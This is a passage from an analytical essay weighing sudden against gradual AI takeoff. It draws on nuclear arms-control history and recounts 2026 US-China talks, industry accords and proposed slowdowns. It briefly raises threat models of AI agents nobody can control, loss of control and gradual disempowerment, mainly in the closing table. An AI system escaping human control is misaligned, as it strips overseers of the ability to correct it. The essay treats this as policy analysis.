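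The lessons people learn depend on which changes come first. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has modest effects until a breakthrough produces superintelligence, with a "turbocharged economy", in which AI spreads through many industries before superintelligence arrives. Forethought considers the silent path unusually dangerous because officials would face superintelligence with much the same institutions as today. In a turbocharged economy, people would already have learned by trial and error how to manage AI agents roughly as capable as themselves. Society might also be richer and more willing to pay for safety.

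But an economy accelerated by AI could equally produce mass unemployment, secretive decisions by small elites and new weapons that trigger wars. Forethought considers a third path, in which AI first improves forecasting and helps large groups coordinate, and thinks it would generally be good to have these changes early. A decade would be worth more if governments got better at negotiating than if they mainly got better weapons.

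### How more time could increase the danger

A gradual takeoff could leave several states with dangerous AI, where a sudden one might leave only one or two. Nuclear weapons spread in a similar way, from one country in 1945 to five by the end of 1964. Two AI powers form only one pair that might go to war, but ten form 45. Most of those pairs would be on good terms, but each hostile pair would need its own arrangements for handling a crisis.

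A longer takeoff also means more years of uncertainty. In the RAND and Perry World House volume by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps calls these years the "pre-AGI zone" and argues that they may be more dangerous than AGI itself. In her view, governments that know little about a rival assume the worst and arm themselves. She cites 1945 to 1962 as a precedent, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AGI could eventually reduce such uncertainty by helping leaders predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

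The Cuban crisis fits this argument poorly. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown American officials that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than they had feared, and they publicly announced their superiority. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, put missiles in Cuba the following year partly to make up for that shortage. So the most dangerous crisis of the period came after one of its biggest uncertainties had shrunk, and partly because both sides knew who was behind.

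Kreps prefers a fast, open race, on the assumption that governments could follow each other's progress through published tests and AI projects' use of computing power and energy. But she acknowledges that a state may lose ground if it reveals its progress while its rival hides its own. Brundage, who disagrees with her in the same volume, points out that haste was already making companies less careful in 2025. They tested new models for days or weeks, whereas some had earlier held models back for months. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did.

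Suppose the chance of a major war is 1 percent in every year before AGI. Over 20 years, the total risk of war is about 18 percent. If the transition took three years instead, the total risk would be lower unless the yearly risk rose above about 6.5 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Kreps in effect thinks speed and openness would keep the yearly risk low, while Brundage thinks speed would raise it sharply.

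Gradual harm may also fail to provoke any response. Barak notes that governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change. He doubts that extra time would automatically help if the dangers of AI are as spread out and politically disputed as those of climate change. He guesses that if AI goes badly, it will probably be through a "hot mess" of many causes.

In one version he sketches, people blame AI for job losses, so fewer data centres get built, and companies save their scarce computing power for their best customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but limited attack. The American government panics and withdraws all new models from general use, which leaves the strongest systems inside laboratories and security agencies. China stops publishing its models and begins its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted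 to strike first.

This sequence has many steps, and any of them might not happen, but it is one way a gradual takeoff could turn into a hidden race. Officials who restrict a dangerous model also make it harder for other countries to see how far AI has advanced. By the last step, the world would have been through years of domestic strain and would also face the secrecy of a sudden takeoff.

### A century of change in ten years

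A decade-long takeoff has visible stages but could still be too fast for governments. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to do research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, it compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into one decade. On that timescale, the Manhattan Project begins three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to an ultimatum.

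Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the real decisions. He later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. But people can't think or build trust ten times as fast, and elections and committee meetings have fixed schedules. Forethought compares this mismatch to technology advancing at its normal pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they had to give at least 15 days' public notice. If progress were ten times as fast, a month's delay would matter as much as a ten-month delay does now.

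Forethought does not claim that such progress would be worse than the usual kind, and AI advisers could speed up some of the work. Institutions can also hurry in an emergency, as they did with the vaccine, which would normally have taken many years to develop. Still, the argument weakens any simple preference for a gradual takeoff. Safety depends on how fast the world changes compared with how fast governments can agree on a response, and a ten-year takeoff could outpace governments almost as badly as a one-year takeoff.

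### How long nuclear arms control took

Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case of rival powers trying to control a new technology. In June 1946 the United States proposed to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, rejected the plan. Little followed until 1963, apart from a treaty on Antarctica and a temporary pause in testing. By then the American stockpile had grown from a handful of bombs to more than 25,000.

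| Step | Nuclear weapons | Years after 1945 | AI by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal or high-level talks | American plan for international control, 1946 | 1 | US-China talks in California, 2023 |
| Emergency channel | Washington-Moscow hotline, 1963 | 18 | Agreed in September 2026, with the details still to settle |
| Limits on testing or training | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 18 | Voluntary delays by companies |
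| Duty to warn of accidents | US-Soviet agreement, 1971 | 26 | Planned as part of the emergency channel |
| Limits on arsenals or capability | First strategic arms agreements, 1972 | 27 | None |

Diplomats have moved faster on AI than they did on nuclear weapons, at least in the early steps. The two leading AI powers agreed on an emergency channel less than four years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But the comparison depends on the starting date. ChatGPT was not a weapon, and if AI's equivalent of 1945 is still to come, governments have started unusually early.

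Fear seems to have mattered more than time. The United States and the Soviet Union went through seventeen years of nuclear rivalry without a hotline. They agreed to set one up within eight months of the Cuban missile crisis, during which one of Khrushchev's messages took about half a day to reach Kennedy. The test ban followed less than two months later. This matches Barak's contrast between COVID-19 and climate change. A gradual takeoff may therefore help most if it includes frightening accidents that do limited damage, but governments can't count on such accidents.

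Time still helped once governments had begun to act. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Nine have them today, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968. If nuclear weapons had spread as quickly as good AI models do, diplomats would have had no time to negotiate the treaty.

AI will be harder to control by treaty than nuclear weapons, even if governments want to control it. The test ban did not cover underground explosions because the two sides could not agree how to check for them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same volume as Kreps, argue that nearly all AI has this problem. Nuclear programmes use distinctive facilities that rivals can observe, whereas military and civilian AI are often the same system. Inspectors would need to see so many military and commercial secrets that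 few states would let them in. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example by requiring separate hardware. That would help rivals judge each other's intentions, but it would not slow AI development.

### What governments did with their time in 2026

American and Chinese officials first tried to discuss AI emergencies well before 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to export controls. That November the two governments still agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed under President Trump and revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments.

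Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in May to begin a dialogue on AI and in September to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. One expert told VOA that before the channel can work, both countries must require their own companies to report serious incidents and agree on how serious an incident has to be to be reported. Another expert thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

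The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the more general Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. Neither government can easily check such a promise, and an officer who approves every recommendation in a few seconds would still technically be involved.

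Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The United States was therefore trying to slow China's AI programme while asking China to share information about accidents. Washington and Moscow held crisis talks during the Cold War despite their rivalry, so cooperation is still possible. But in 2024 Chinese officials saw American safety proposals partly as an attempt to hold China back, and each new restriction gives them a reason to keep thinking so.

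At home, the American government relied on promises from companies. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026)). The companies promised to monitor their models, have internal teams and outside auditors check the monitoring, and have a board committee review the results. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)).

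Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in early December the companies that had signed the accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. A company that missed these deadlines would risk little more than embarrassment.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They argued that no company or country could realistically slow down alone. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace on 12 September, and that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed the idea within nine hours.

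Eleven weeks later there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) points out. On 30 November Amodei published detailed proposals for legislation, including independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a 60- to 90-day wait before a company can use a new model to develop the next one.

A legally required wait between models would slow a sudden takeoff far more than a gradual one. If a company needs a year to get from one model to the next, a three-month wait stretches that to 15 months and slows progress by a fifth. If AI had cut the interval to one month, the same wait would stretch it to four months and slow progress by three-quarters. This assumes that the company can't use its older models to make up the time. A law in the United States also would not bind developers in China.

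OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human ability and raising the limits as safeguards improved. They did not explain what would happen to a company that broke the limits, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The article adds that competitors who agreed among themselves to slow down might be breaking antitrust law, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether companies could make such an agreement. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, objected that large laboratories could afford Amodei's rules while small developers could not. He has a point about the cost, though Amodei wanted the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier.

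The clearest slowdown was at Anthropic, which postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)). Smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the delay.

On this record, governments respond quickly to a scare with talks and promises, but find it much harder to adopt binding rules for themselves or their companies. The lack of a law by December suggests that a takeoff lasting less than a year would be over before any binding rule took effect. It doesn't prove that Congress would fail to act during a longer takeoff, because two and a half months is a short time to pass a law.

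### How the two paths compare

A slower takeoff looks less likely to lead to the worst outcomes, which are dominance by one actor and a sudden loss of control. It is worse for dependence, and its effect on the risk of war is mixed.

| Danger | Worse in | Why |
|---|---|---|
| War | Sudden for a planned attack, gradual for smaller wars and sabotage | A sudden fall in relative power tempts a state to attack far more than a slow one, as the bargaining example showed, provided the state sees it coming. A gradual takeoff arms more countries and leaves more years in which a dispute can get out of hand. |
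| Dominance by one actor | Sudden | A lead of a few months can be longer than the whole takeoff. In a gradual takeoff rivals can copy the leader, and in Sytsma's simulations they often stopped a slowly growing lead but rarely an intelligence explosion. |
| Economic breakdown | Sudden, if firms adopt AI as fast as it improves | Workers, lenders and tax authorities have no time to adjust. Gradual losses are easier to cushion, but they last longer and can turn voters against trade. |
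| Dependence | Gradual | Firms and ministries rebuild their work around foreign models over many years, and leaving gets harder each year. A sudden takeoff is too short for this, though everyone may end up under the winner's control. |
| Loss of control | Sudden | Developers may have only weeks to find and fix a dangerous flaw. In a gradual takeoff they can learn from weaker systems, but more developers have a chance to make a serious mistake, and people may still give up control one institution at a time, as in gradual disempowerment. |
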